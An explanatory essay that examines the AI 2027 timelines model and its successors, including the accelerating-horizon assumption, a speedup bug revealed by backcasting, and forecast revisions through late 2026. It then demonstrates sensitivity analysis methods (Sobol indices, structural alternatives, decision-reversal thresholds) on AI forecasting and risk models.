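1. AI starts in early 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.
2. A forecaster chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and a second forecaster chose 1.5 months.
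3. A curve gives the time needed to get from the starting horizon to the required one.
4. The model adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
5. It then shortens the total, because better AI speeds up AI research along the way.

In 45 percent of the runs, each doubling of the horizon in step 3 takes 10 percent less time than the last. In most of the other runs, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and in 10 percent of all runs, each doubling takes longer than the last.

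### A curve with a final date

On the 10 percent curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches T/α and never exceeds it. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. Here it is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The simulations started in April 2025, so this curve passes every finite horizon by January 2029.

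As titotal points out, an AI could therefore start with a horizon of a nanosecond and still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The formula shows how little the start matters. Taking ten years as about 20,000 working hours, the time needed to reach that horizon is:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | All doublings 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
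| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

These figures exclude any speedup from AI research. On the accelerating curve, making the first AI 60 billion times worse delays the forecast date by eight months. A Reddit user ran the model's own code with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

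An accelerating curve can also hide disagreement between forecasters. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times as long as the second forecaster's, so they disagree widely about what a superhuman coder has to do. This difference separates their dates by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only about 8 months on the accelerating curve. Two forecasters can therefore seem to agree on a date mainly because they use the same curve.

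The 10 percent has a much larger effect:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to a ten-year horizon | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | None |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

The original model used exactly 10 percent in every run that had this curve. Its Monte Carlo simulation therefore left out the uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers, though the output looked like a full account of the uncertainty because the simulation drew other inputs at random. Lifland added a range for this number in a revision published around the time of the critique.

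The 4.5-month doubling time had an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months, and its central value reflects recent progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Starting from 210 days, or about seven months, moves the limit to 70 months and the ten-year horizon to 57. The model thus started from a recent, faster rate of progress and assumed further acceleration.

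### Would a weaker AI also improve more slowly?

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the nanosecond test well. The group thinks the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the starting doubling time.

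The result is very different if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 159 years. The test therefore doesn't show that an accelerating curve is absurd.

It does show that two of the model's inputs should change together, while the program lets a user change them separately. This matters for realistic changes too. If the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the ten-year horizon arrives less than a month later in the code, but five months later if the doubling time also changes as the group recommends. The group replied to another of titotal's criticisms that uncertainty about the starting horizon wouldn't affect the result much, which is true of the code but less true of the curve the group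 had in mind.

### The case for accelerating horizons

The AI Futures Project agrees that its original reasons for the accelerating curve were underdeveloped, but it now thinks the curve deserved more than 45 percent. Its main argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential curve.

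titotal finds infinite horizons unreasonable, because a person with an enormous amount of time could accomplish a great deal. The two sides partly mean different things. If a horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, some tasks will always be too hard. If it measures AI against people, the AI only has to match them at every length, and an infinite value makes sense. The group still gives some probability to a horizon that is extremely long but finite.

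Its other argument is that long tasks depend on shared skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Improving the shared skills should help with many long tasks at once, so later doublings should be easier.

These arguments support acceleration at some point but don't establish when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate the acceleration from experience with coding projects, without first checking what the estimates implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks suggested that each doubling needs about 7 percent less effective compute than the last. Comparing weeks with years suggested 30 percent less. A single constant percentage can't match both, and Lifland admits that the chosen curve is probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. The successor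 model still kept the same type of curve, with a central value of 8 percent, because Lifland found no better one that was equally simple.

The original write-up also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this was evidence of acceleration. titotal showed that it is probably evidence against acceleration, because shrinking delays bunch release dates together and make progress in public models look faster than progress inside the companies. The AI Futures Project accepted that the original argument was flawed.

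### A bug that a look backwards would have caught

Step 5 of the method multiplies the speed of software research by a factor that rises as AI improves. With Lifland's settings, the factor starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Between those points, the program multiplied the factor by the same amount over each equal stretch of progress. Halfway through that progress, the factor was the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06.

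Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the factor above 1, which is what AI adds. That part goes from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway there it should be 0.87, giving a factor of 1.87. The model then averages the factor with 1, because AI doesn't speed up the growth of computing power. Overall progress at the halfway point should therefore have been 1.43 times its normal speed, but the model had it at 2.03 times.

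titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which forecasters call a backcast. For 2022 the factor came out at around 0.6. A value below 1 makes no sense here, because 1 stands for research without any help from AI. The code also implied a much larger speedup since 2022 than the second forecaster's own estimate, which was between 3 and 30 percent.

The speedups applied to the runs with constant doublings too, so those runs also accelerated in calendar time. A reader who saw "exponential" in the write-up could easily picture a slower curve than the model used. The AI Futures Project has since added a clarification.

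Fixing the bug alone makes the median arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months later. Combined with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few that the group found itself, the fix moves the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group considers revisions of this size normal in a young field and says that 2027 remained plausible. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but a reader who relied on the original median was using a date more than two years earlier than the corrected model gives.

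The fix also changed which curve matched METR's historical data. With the bug, the accelerating curve fitted poorly and the constant one fairly well. Without it, the accelerating curve fits much better, while the constant one fits worse at the earliest points and better from 2024 onwards. The AI Futures Project admits that the accelerating curve's good fit was partly luck, since nobody had tested it before publication, and that a test would have exposed the bug.

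### A fit that the code ignored and a graph it didn't draw

The second version of the model, which the group preferred, begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on these tasks to predict when AI would match the best human. An S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and they assumed one about a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already close to its maximum and never reaching the human level. That prediction isn't credible either, but it shows that the predicted date depended mostly on the assumed ceiling.

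None of this affected the simulation directly, because the code didn't use the fit. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead. The fitted curve gave an 80 percent interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031. The group replied that the write-up listed these ranges and gave reasons for departing from the fit, and it has since made the distinction clearer. A forecaster may have good reasons to widen an interval, but someone checking the model should examine those reasons, because the date depends on them more than on the curve.

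AI 2027 also had a well-known graph of time horizons rising towards 2027. The model had not produced the curve, which the group intended as a simplified illustration. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, although the model used 10 percent. The group later found that the program behind the graph had its own error. It applied the 15 percent to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself. As a result, the graph rose faster in 2025 than nearly all of the model's runs.

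That error affected how people judged the forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph. Growth was therefore either about on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve someone took to be the forecast.

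### How the successor moved the date

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model replaced both versions. It starts its simulation in 2012, so every run produces a past that users can compare with the record. With Lifland's central settings and accelerating horizons in both models, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

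| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before it can automate all coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item includes the bug and the group's unnoticed assumption that software progress doesn't get harder. The new model gives only a 9 percent chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. The group says better modelling changed its forecasts more than new evidence did. Varying only the old model's inputs could not have revealed that the model left out compute for experiments.

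Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes came mainly from new inputs rather than new equations. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that cut makes the forecast about six months earlier if the doubling time stays constant, and less if it shrinks.

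Some of the gap between the two forecasters comes from outside the model. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that, apart from their different settings, the biggest difference is their intuition about how soon progress in coding agents will lead to full automation.

#### August 2026

The August revision moved the forecast dates only slightly, but it removed the shortcut of assuming that people alone produce today's progress. That assumption was nearly true when AI helped little. Once AI was speeding up research, the program underestimated how fast effective compute was growing. It therefore overestimated how much progress each unit of effective compute produced, which made the forecast dates too early.

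The forecasters also added the missing retraining time, which they had noticed while working on policy proposals, so the model can now represent policies that limit compute. An outsider could have found the shortcut and the missing retraining time by reading the program, but would have had to ask the forecasters to learn that they disagreed about whether their dates allowed for government slowdowns.

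*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made the model less reliant on time horizons. The AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the level of AI needed for the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models would be, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose their settings. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its forecasters tried not to look at results before choosing settings, although Lifland first saw the results of a simplified version of the programmer method. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an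 Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

### The surprise of November 2026

The latest forecasts are much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters' probabilities that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

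The main reason was a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported METR's central estimate that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave central values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

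Even the most aggressive set of August forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The forecasters acknowledge that their model was wrong and haven't settled on an explanation. For now, they keep the model but discard every run that doesn't match the 1.7. The remaining runs have a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the date later, because most runs that match only the November figure grow faster than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

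Discarding runs is a reasonable way to learn about parameters, but it can't correct errors in the model's equations. If something outside the model caused the surprise, the remaining runs will match it only through unusual parameter values, which then carry over into the forecast. The forecasters also use several simple extrapolations that don't depend on the full model and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These are a useful check on the February date, which comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range.

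The shape of this curve is also disputed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, found that METR's data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would leave less of the speedup to attribute to AI. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't account for the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

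*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that more compute for experiments may be driving the acceleration. If so, the speedup would depend on a growing supply of chips, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it as if automation alone were the cause.

### What a track record can confirm

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. This is a good record for a scenario that many readers had dismissed as science fiction. It also compares well with other forecasts. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had mostly expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

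But a pace is an average over many kinds of prediction. The February figure combined benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power with estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the research speedup was behind, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it started. The research speedup matters most to whether a takeoff happens, but the average can be high even when the speedup is behind. By November the research speedup had moved ahead by about five months, according to Lifland and colleagues.

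Accurate predictions over a short period also do little to establish a curve's shape. Suppose the 10 percent curve from April 2025 had been exactly right for 16 months, as the horizon grew from 15 minutes to 4.5 hours. Steady doublings every 3.8 months would have produced the same 4.5 hours, but they reach a ten-year horizon after 62 months, while the 10 percent curve gets there two years sooner, after 37.

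The gap is easier to see after 30 months, when the accelerating curve is at about 340 hours and the steady one at about 56, but by then the accelerating curve is only seven months from the ten-year horizon. Measuring such long horizons is also expensive, because METR has to build the tasks and pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have to stop by 2027, just when the data could distinguish the two curves.

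titotal makes the same point with six curves that all arguably fit the data available in mid-2025, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring certain points. On these curves, an AI reaches at least one of the two forecasters' required horizons as early as mid-2026, or never does. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique, and answered that forecasting is still better than refusing to try. People do have to make decisions that depend on these dates, so the answer is reasonable, but it supports publishing several curves more than it supports any one of them.

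A wrong equation can have a better forecasting record than its corrected version. With Lifland's central settings and a path equal to 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, the buggy April 2025 formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 by November 2026, while the corrected formula gives about 1.2. METR's estimate implies 1.7, which is closer to the buggy formula's result. This suggests that the corrected model underestimates how much AI helps, or that something else is speeding up progress. It doesn't justify restoring the buggy formula, which produces nonsense for 2022.

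It is easier to show that a model's structure is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The 2022 backcast was enough to show that the speedup formula was wrong, and an outcome with a probability below 4 percent under the model is a strong reason to look for a missing cause. Forecasters can learn more from a track record if they publish each rival curve's predictions in advance, and the date by which measurements should distinguish the curves.

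Forecasters also need to specify which tasks the horizon covers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

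The effect of a 33-fold error on a forecast date depends on the curve. In the April 2025 model, starting with a horizon 33 times shorter delays the ten-year horizon by only about 3 months if nothing else changes. The delay is 23 months if every doubling takes the same time, and 32 months with the group's recommended adjustment to the doubling time.

Success at one stage of a model also doesn't confirm the next. Tadepalli points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Model also assumes that an AI that can do that research will soon master everything else. Anthropic's progress, however fast, doesn't test this second step. Critics who expect long timelines often reject it, for example because they argue that AI would first need to collect data in fields outside AI research.

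## Running a sensitivity analysis that reaches the structure

titotal found several faults in the AI 2027 timelines model by changing one thing and watching what happened to the date. A sensitivity analysis does this systematically. The analyst varies one input at a time, then varies all the inputs together and divides the variation in the output among them, and finally changes the equations. A model with a single formula is enough to show what each step finds and what it misses.

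### A formula with three inputs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to forecast the Automated Coder from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. At an uplift of 2x, programmers finish in one month what would otherwise take them two. The group subtracts 1 from the uplift, which leaves only what AI adds, and assumes that this remainder doubles at a steady pace:

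months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of 5 months, a present uplift of 2x and a final uplift of 20x. On these estimates, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

All three inputs are uncertain. METR measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4x on average in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project corrects this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model accounts for some of the rise. Its full model puts the final uplift at 32x in the median case, not 20x.

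### One input at a time

The ranges below are illustrative and centred on Kokotajlo's estimates. Each row changes one input and leaves the other two alone:

| Input | Range | Months at the low end | Months at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 1.25x to 5x | 31 | 11 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 6.5 months | 15 | 28 |
| Final uplift | 10.5x to 39x | 16 | 26 |

METR's lowest figure, 1.04x, is outside the first range and would give about 44 months.

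This step is quick, and any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. It also helps find mistakes. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) points out that a strong effect from an input that should be irrelevant can reveal an error in the concept or the code. In the nanosecond test of the AI 2027 model, by contrast, an input that should have mattered a great deal had little effect.

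But the table changes only one input at a time. If all three inputs take their fastest values, the formula gives about 4 months, and if all three take their slowest, it gives 47. Someone who read only the table would think the answer was between 11 and 31 months.

Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible combinations as a cube, with one dimension for each input. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills a quarter of one percent.

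Testing only the two ends of a range can also hide an effect. Gan varies how quickly safety research produces knowledge while holding the strength of the contest between labs fixed. Racing labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research when safety research works at three quarters of its baseline speed, 50 percent at the baseline, and 95 percent again at twice the baseline. The share is high at both ends because slow learning makes delay less useful and fast learning leaves less danger to avoid. A chart that compared only the lowest and highest speeds would show no effect on how labs divide their compute.

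Many analysts stop at this step anyway. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. In AI forecasting, Epoch AI published a ranking of the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model and called it a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

### All inputs together

The next step is to let every input vary at once and ask how much of the output's variance each one explains. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

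S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] / V(y)

Here y is the output, x_i is one of the inputs, and V(y) is the variance of the output when all the inputs vary. E(y | x_i) is the average output when x_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index S_i is high if that average changes a lot as x_i changes. When the inputs are independent, S_i is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning x_i exactly.

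A computer can estimate the index for almost any model by running the model many times in pairs. Both runs in a pair use the same value of x_i, but each draws all the other inputs afresh. The correlation between the two sets of outputs is the estimate of S_i.

The uplift formula is simple enough to work out by hand. If every doubling time between 3.5 and 6.5 months is equally likely, the doubling time has a variance of 3²/12, or 0.75. The formula multiplies the doubling time by 4.25 doublings on average, so the doubling time contributes 0.75 × 4.25², or 13.5, to the variance of the result.

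Present uplift matters because it affects how many doublings are still to come. AI's present contribution ranges from 0.25 to 4, a span of four doublings. If we treat every point along that span as equally likely, the variance is 4²/12, or 1.33, and multiplying by the square of the average doubling time gives 33.3. The same method works for final uplift, whose range spans two doublings.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
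|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 33.3 | 59% |
| Doubling time | 13.5 | 24% |
| Final uplift | 8.3 | 15% |
| Interactions | 1.3 | 2% |
| Total | 56.5 | 100% |

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 7.5 months. Learning the present uplift exactly would cut it to 4.8.

An analyst with these ranges should therefore measure present uplift next. Surveys are a poor way to do it. If employees always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the error cancels out of the doubling time but not out of the present uplift. A twofold overstatement makes the forecast one doubling, or five months, too early. A better method would be a trial inside an AI company that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, and doesn't let engineers opt out to avoid working without it.

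This advice depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the doubling time could be anything from 2 to 8 months, it would account for 54 percent of the variance and present uplift for 33 percent, so the doubling time would be the better thing to measure. Extending the original range for present uplift down to 1.04x would raise uplift's share of the variance from 59 to 73 percent. Analysts should therefore publish their reasons for each range along with the sensitivity indices.

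Modellers may also have a motive to choose convenient ranges. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers sometimes narrow their input ranges because an honest analysis would give an embarrassingly wide range of results. They add that industries tend to exaggerate uncertainty in disputes over regulation, while regulators tend to play it down.

#### Interactions in a takeoff model

Interactions are small in the uplift formula, but they can be large when the output is a yes or no. Tadepalli published Sobol indices for a takeoff model in which an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If one condition fails, changes that affect only the other do not change the output.

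The first-order indices are 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for growth in research staff, and 0.05 for the other four inputs combined. They add up to 0.61, so interactions account for the remaining 39 percent of the variance. The total-order index includes them:

T_i = 1 − V[E(y | all inputs except x_i)] / V(y)

Tadepalli reports that learning every input except efficiency growth would remove 24 percent of the variance. The total-order index for efficiency growth is therefore 0.76, well above its first-order index of 0.45. An analyst can use first-order indices to decide what to measure first and total-order indices to decide which inputs they can safely hold fixed. An input with a total-order index near zero has almost no effect, even in combination with others.

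Tadepalli ran a global sensitivity analysis of a takeoff model, but nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of an AI race model. Gan's appendix is detailed but mostly changes one assumption at a time. A Monte Carlo simulation isn't a substitute for a global sensitivity analysis, because it shows how uncertain the output is without showing which inputs are responsible.

#### What the indices leave out

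Sobol indices cover only the inputs that someone chose to vary. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so that input has no index. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning from Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis that an analysis finds the sensitivity of a parameter in an equation, "not the sensitivity of the parameter in nature".

Knowing which inputs matter most also doesn't show which policy is best. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) describes a company that wanted to lower its unit cost. Varying one input at a time showed that the price of concrete mattered most, and a Monte Carlo simulation showed that improving several inputs together could roughly halve the cost. The company still couldn't choose an investment, because each upgrade it could buy would change several inputs at once.

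AI policies also change several inputs at once. Suppose a rule limits how AI companies use their own coding agents, which lowers present uplift from 2x to 1.5x and lengthens the doubling time from 5 months to 6. The lower uplift alone delays the Automated Coder by about 5 months and the longer doubling time alone by about 4, but together they delay it by about 10. An analyst comparing policies should therefore list everything each policy changes and run those changes together. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists this kind of decision support as a use of the method separate from finding which new data would be most valuable.

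### Changing the equations

The uplift formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time, and no value of its three inputs can change that. To test it, the analyst writes rival equations and runs each of them over the same ranges:

| Each later doubling takes | Months with central inputs | Average of all runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 18.0 | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| The same time | 21.2 | 21.2 | 7.5 |
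| 10% more time | 25.0 | 25.5 | 10.4 |

All three are worth considering. The AI Futures Project expects some acceleration, but Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, thinks the trend could slow if alignment, or AI systems' ability to judge what is true, improves more slowly than their technical skill.

The last column shows the spread within each equation, and the averages show the spread between them. Both belong in the report. If the three equations are weighted equally, the differences between their averages account for about 14 percent of the total variance. In this case, measuring present uplift is more useful than determining the shape of the curve.

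In the AI 2027 model, by contrast, the same 10 percent roughly halved the time to a ten-year horizon. That forecast needed about 16 doublings and this one needs about four, so the shape of the curve affects this one less. The AI Futures Project says it prefers uplift to time horizons partly because uplift is less sensitive to the curve.

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, treated the choice of equation as an input to the analysis. They estimated how much water a wheat crop needs, using two standard evaporation equations whose results can differ by a factor of two or more. An extra input, called a trigger, randomly selected one equation for each run. The results were much more uncertain than with either equation alone. Analysts can calculate a Sobol index for a trigger, as for any other input, and so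 compare the importance of a structural choice directly with that of a parameter.

#### When one equation gives no date

The three curves in the table are similar. Adding the 10 percent to the program as a fourth input would make it an ordinary parameter. Other possible curves differ more. Suppose AI can't speed up a tenth of a programmer's work at all, perhaps because a person has to decide what the software should do. Even if the rest took no time, uplift could never exceed 10x, so it would never reach the 20x that the formula requires.

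The AI Futures Project's full model excludes this possibility because it assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The group considers the alternative unrealistic and may be right, but its simulations can't test the assumption.

An answer of "never" can't be averaged with 21 months, so the analyst has to report it separately, for example as "21 months if AI can eventually do all coding work, and no date if it can't". A ceiling above the target can still delay the date. If AI's contribution follows an S-shaped curve and uplift levels off at 25x, reaching 20x takes about 32 months instead of 21.

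Alternative models sometimes differ in what they measure. Whitfill and Wu, using data from the same companies, got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted chips and −0.10 when they counted experiments. Sometimes the alternative is a new model, like the one that led the AI Futures Project to forecast full coding automation several years later than it had before.

### A risk estimate that fell by a third

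In an entry for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a modeller with experience in health economics showed how a model's structure affects its estimate of AI risk. The modeller started with a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps, such as people building powerful AI and that AI seeking power in harmful ways, and multiplies their probabilities.

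Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that every step happens, but ignores when the steps happen. A solution to alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, prevents an AI catastrophe only if it comes first. A nuclear war or pandemic that destroyed humanity first would also prevent one. The modeller therefore turned the calculation into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe, with dates drawn from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk.

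The probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The modeller held each step's probability at its survey average to isolate the effect of the new structure.

Using only the survey's medians would have hidden this effect. About a fifth of the responses put a solution to alignment before a catastrophe, but the median date for a solution was 2060, a few years after the median for a catastrophe. Taken alone, the medians suggest that alignment comes too late. When the model drew individual dates instead, alignment was sometimes solved before a catastrophe.

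The 6.7 percent isn't necessarily a better estimate. The modeller admits that some survey questions were ambiguous. The new model also treats alignment as a single event that reduces the risk to zero, and some of the drop in AI risk became risk from other catastrophes rather than a higher chance of survival. But the new structure can be used to test whether delay helps, which the old one can't. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in the model.

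Another change of structure could push the estimate the other way. The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's model assumes catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, when safety may instead require several things to go right. With six independent steps that each have a probability of 68 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if catastrophe requires all six and 90 percent if survival does. Refining the 68 percent would do little to settle which structure is closer to the truth.

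### The smallest change that reverses the advice

A decision maker usually needs to know which option is better, and a large change in a forecast may not affect that. An analyst can therefore start from the recommendation and search for the smallest change that would reverse it.

Suppose a government can either introduce a simple reporting rule now or spend 18 months negotiating a stronger agreement with other countries. It prefers the agreement if it will be ready before the Automated Coder arrives. The central forecast of 21 months favours the agreement. Any of these changes alone would favour the rule:

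| Input | Central value | Value that reverses the choice | Distance towards the end of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2x | 2.6x | 32% |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 4.2 months | 51% |
| Final uplift | 20x | 13.1x | 65% |

The last column is the one to use. The doubling time needs the smallest percentage change, about 15 percent, but present uplift is so uncertain that a new measurement could easily put it at 2.6x. The table's distances for uplift are in doublings of AI's contribution, as in the variance calculation.

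Smaller changes can reverse the choice if they happen together. With a present uplift of 2.24x, a doubling time of 4.8 months and a final uplift of 18x, the forecast falls to 18 months. Few people would claim to know any of these inputs that precisely. Changing the equation could also reverse the choice. With all inputs at their central values, this happens if each doubling takes slightly more than 10 percent less time than the last. The government should be told that the model barely favours the agreement, and might do better with a plan that works either way.

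The same search works on race models. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the mutual pause in their moratorium example stops being stable if the risk from racing falls from 15 to about 11 percent (a 25 percent reduction), the cost of catastrophe from 2 to 1.6 (21 percent), or technological uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.065 (35 percent). If all three fall together, a 9 percent reduction in each is enough.

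Structural changes have no common unit, so the analyst can't rank them by their distance from the original model. A list of the changes that reverse the advice, with the evidence that would support each one, is more useful. For the moratorium, one candidate is a third state that keeps racing. Another is a treaty that lets each state observe and respond to the other's moves, which would strengthen the case for pausing.

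### Weights, detail and missing structures

Combining rival equations requires weights, which modellers have to choose because no experiment supplies them. The equal weights for the three uplift curves were one such choice. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also chose weights for their three methods, and gave uplift the most weight. Saltelli and colleagues cite a related concern, that modellers read too much into a collection of models by treating it as a random sample.

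This is a good reason to publish the result from each structure before any average. Analysts can often avoid choosing a weight by calculating the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose an emergency measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 if a software intelligence explosion occurred. The measure is worthwhile if the structures that produce an explosion have a combined weight of more than 10 percent. Someone who puts that weight at 30 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can agree on the measure, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

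A different objection is that adding structure can make a model less informative. Puy and colleagues found that more detailed models tend to give more uncertain results, because extra parts add inputs and interactions among them. One of their examples follows radioactive waste as it leaks from a store, through a buffer and then rock, to people who drink contaminated water. The number of inputs with a real influence rises from one to two, then five, then six, and the uncertainty grows at each stage.

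Adding detail to a model doesn't always make its output much more uncertain. When Puy and colleagues compared three epidemic models, adding vaccination to the simplest one barely changed the uncertainty, while adding several vaccination strategies made it much larger. A wider range also isn't always a worse result. If a simple model's range is narrow only because the model omits something important, its precision is false. Adding compute for experiments to a takeoff model might well widen the forecast, but leaving it out would ignore the scarcity of chips.

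Because the later stages in the waste example are so hard to predict, Puy and colleagues would have regulators limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, not the dose that eventually reaches people. AI policy might benefit from the same approach. If a rule takes effect when measured coding uplift reaches 5x, rather than at the forecast date of superintelligence, it depends on one measurement and not on the later stages of a takeoff model.

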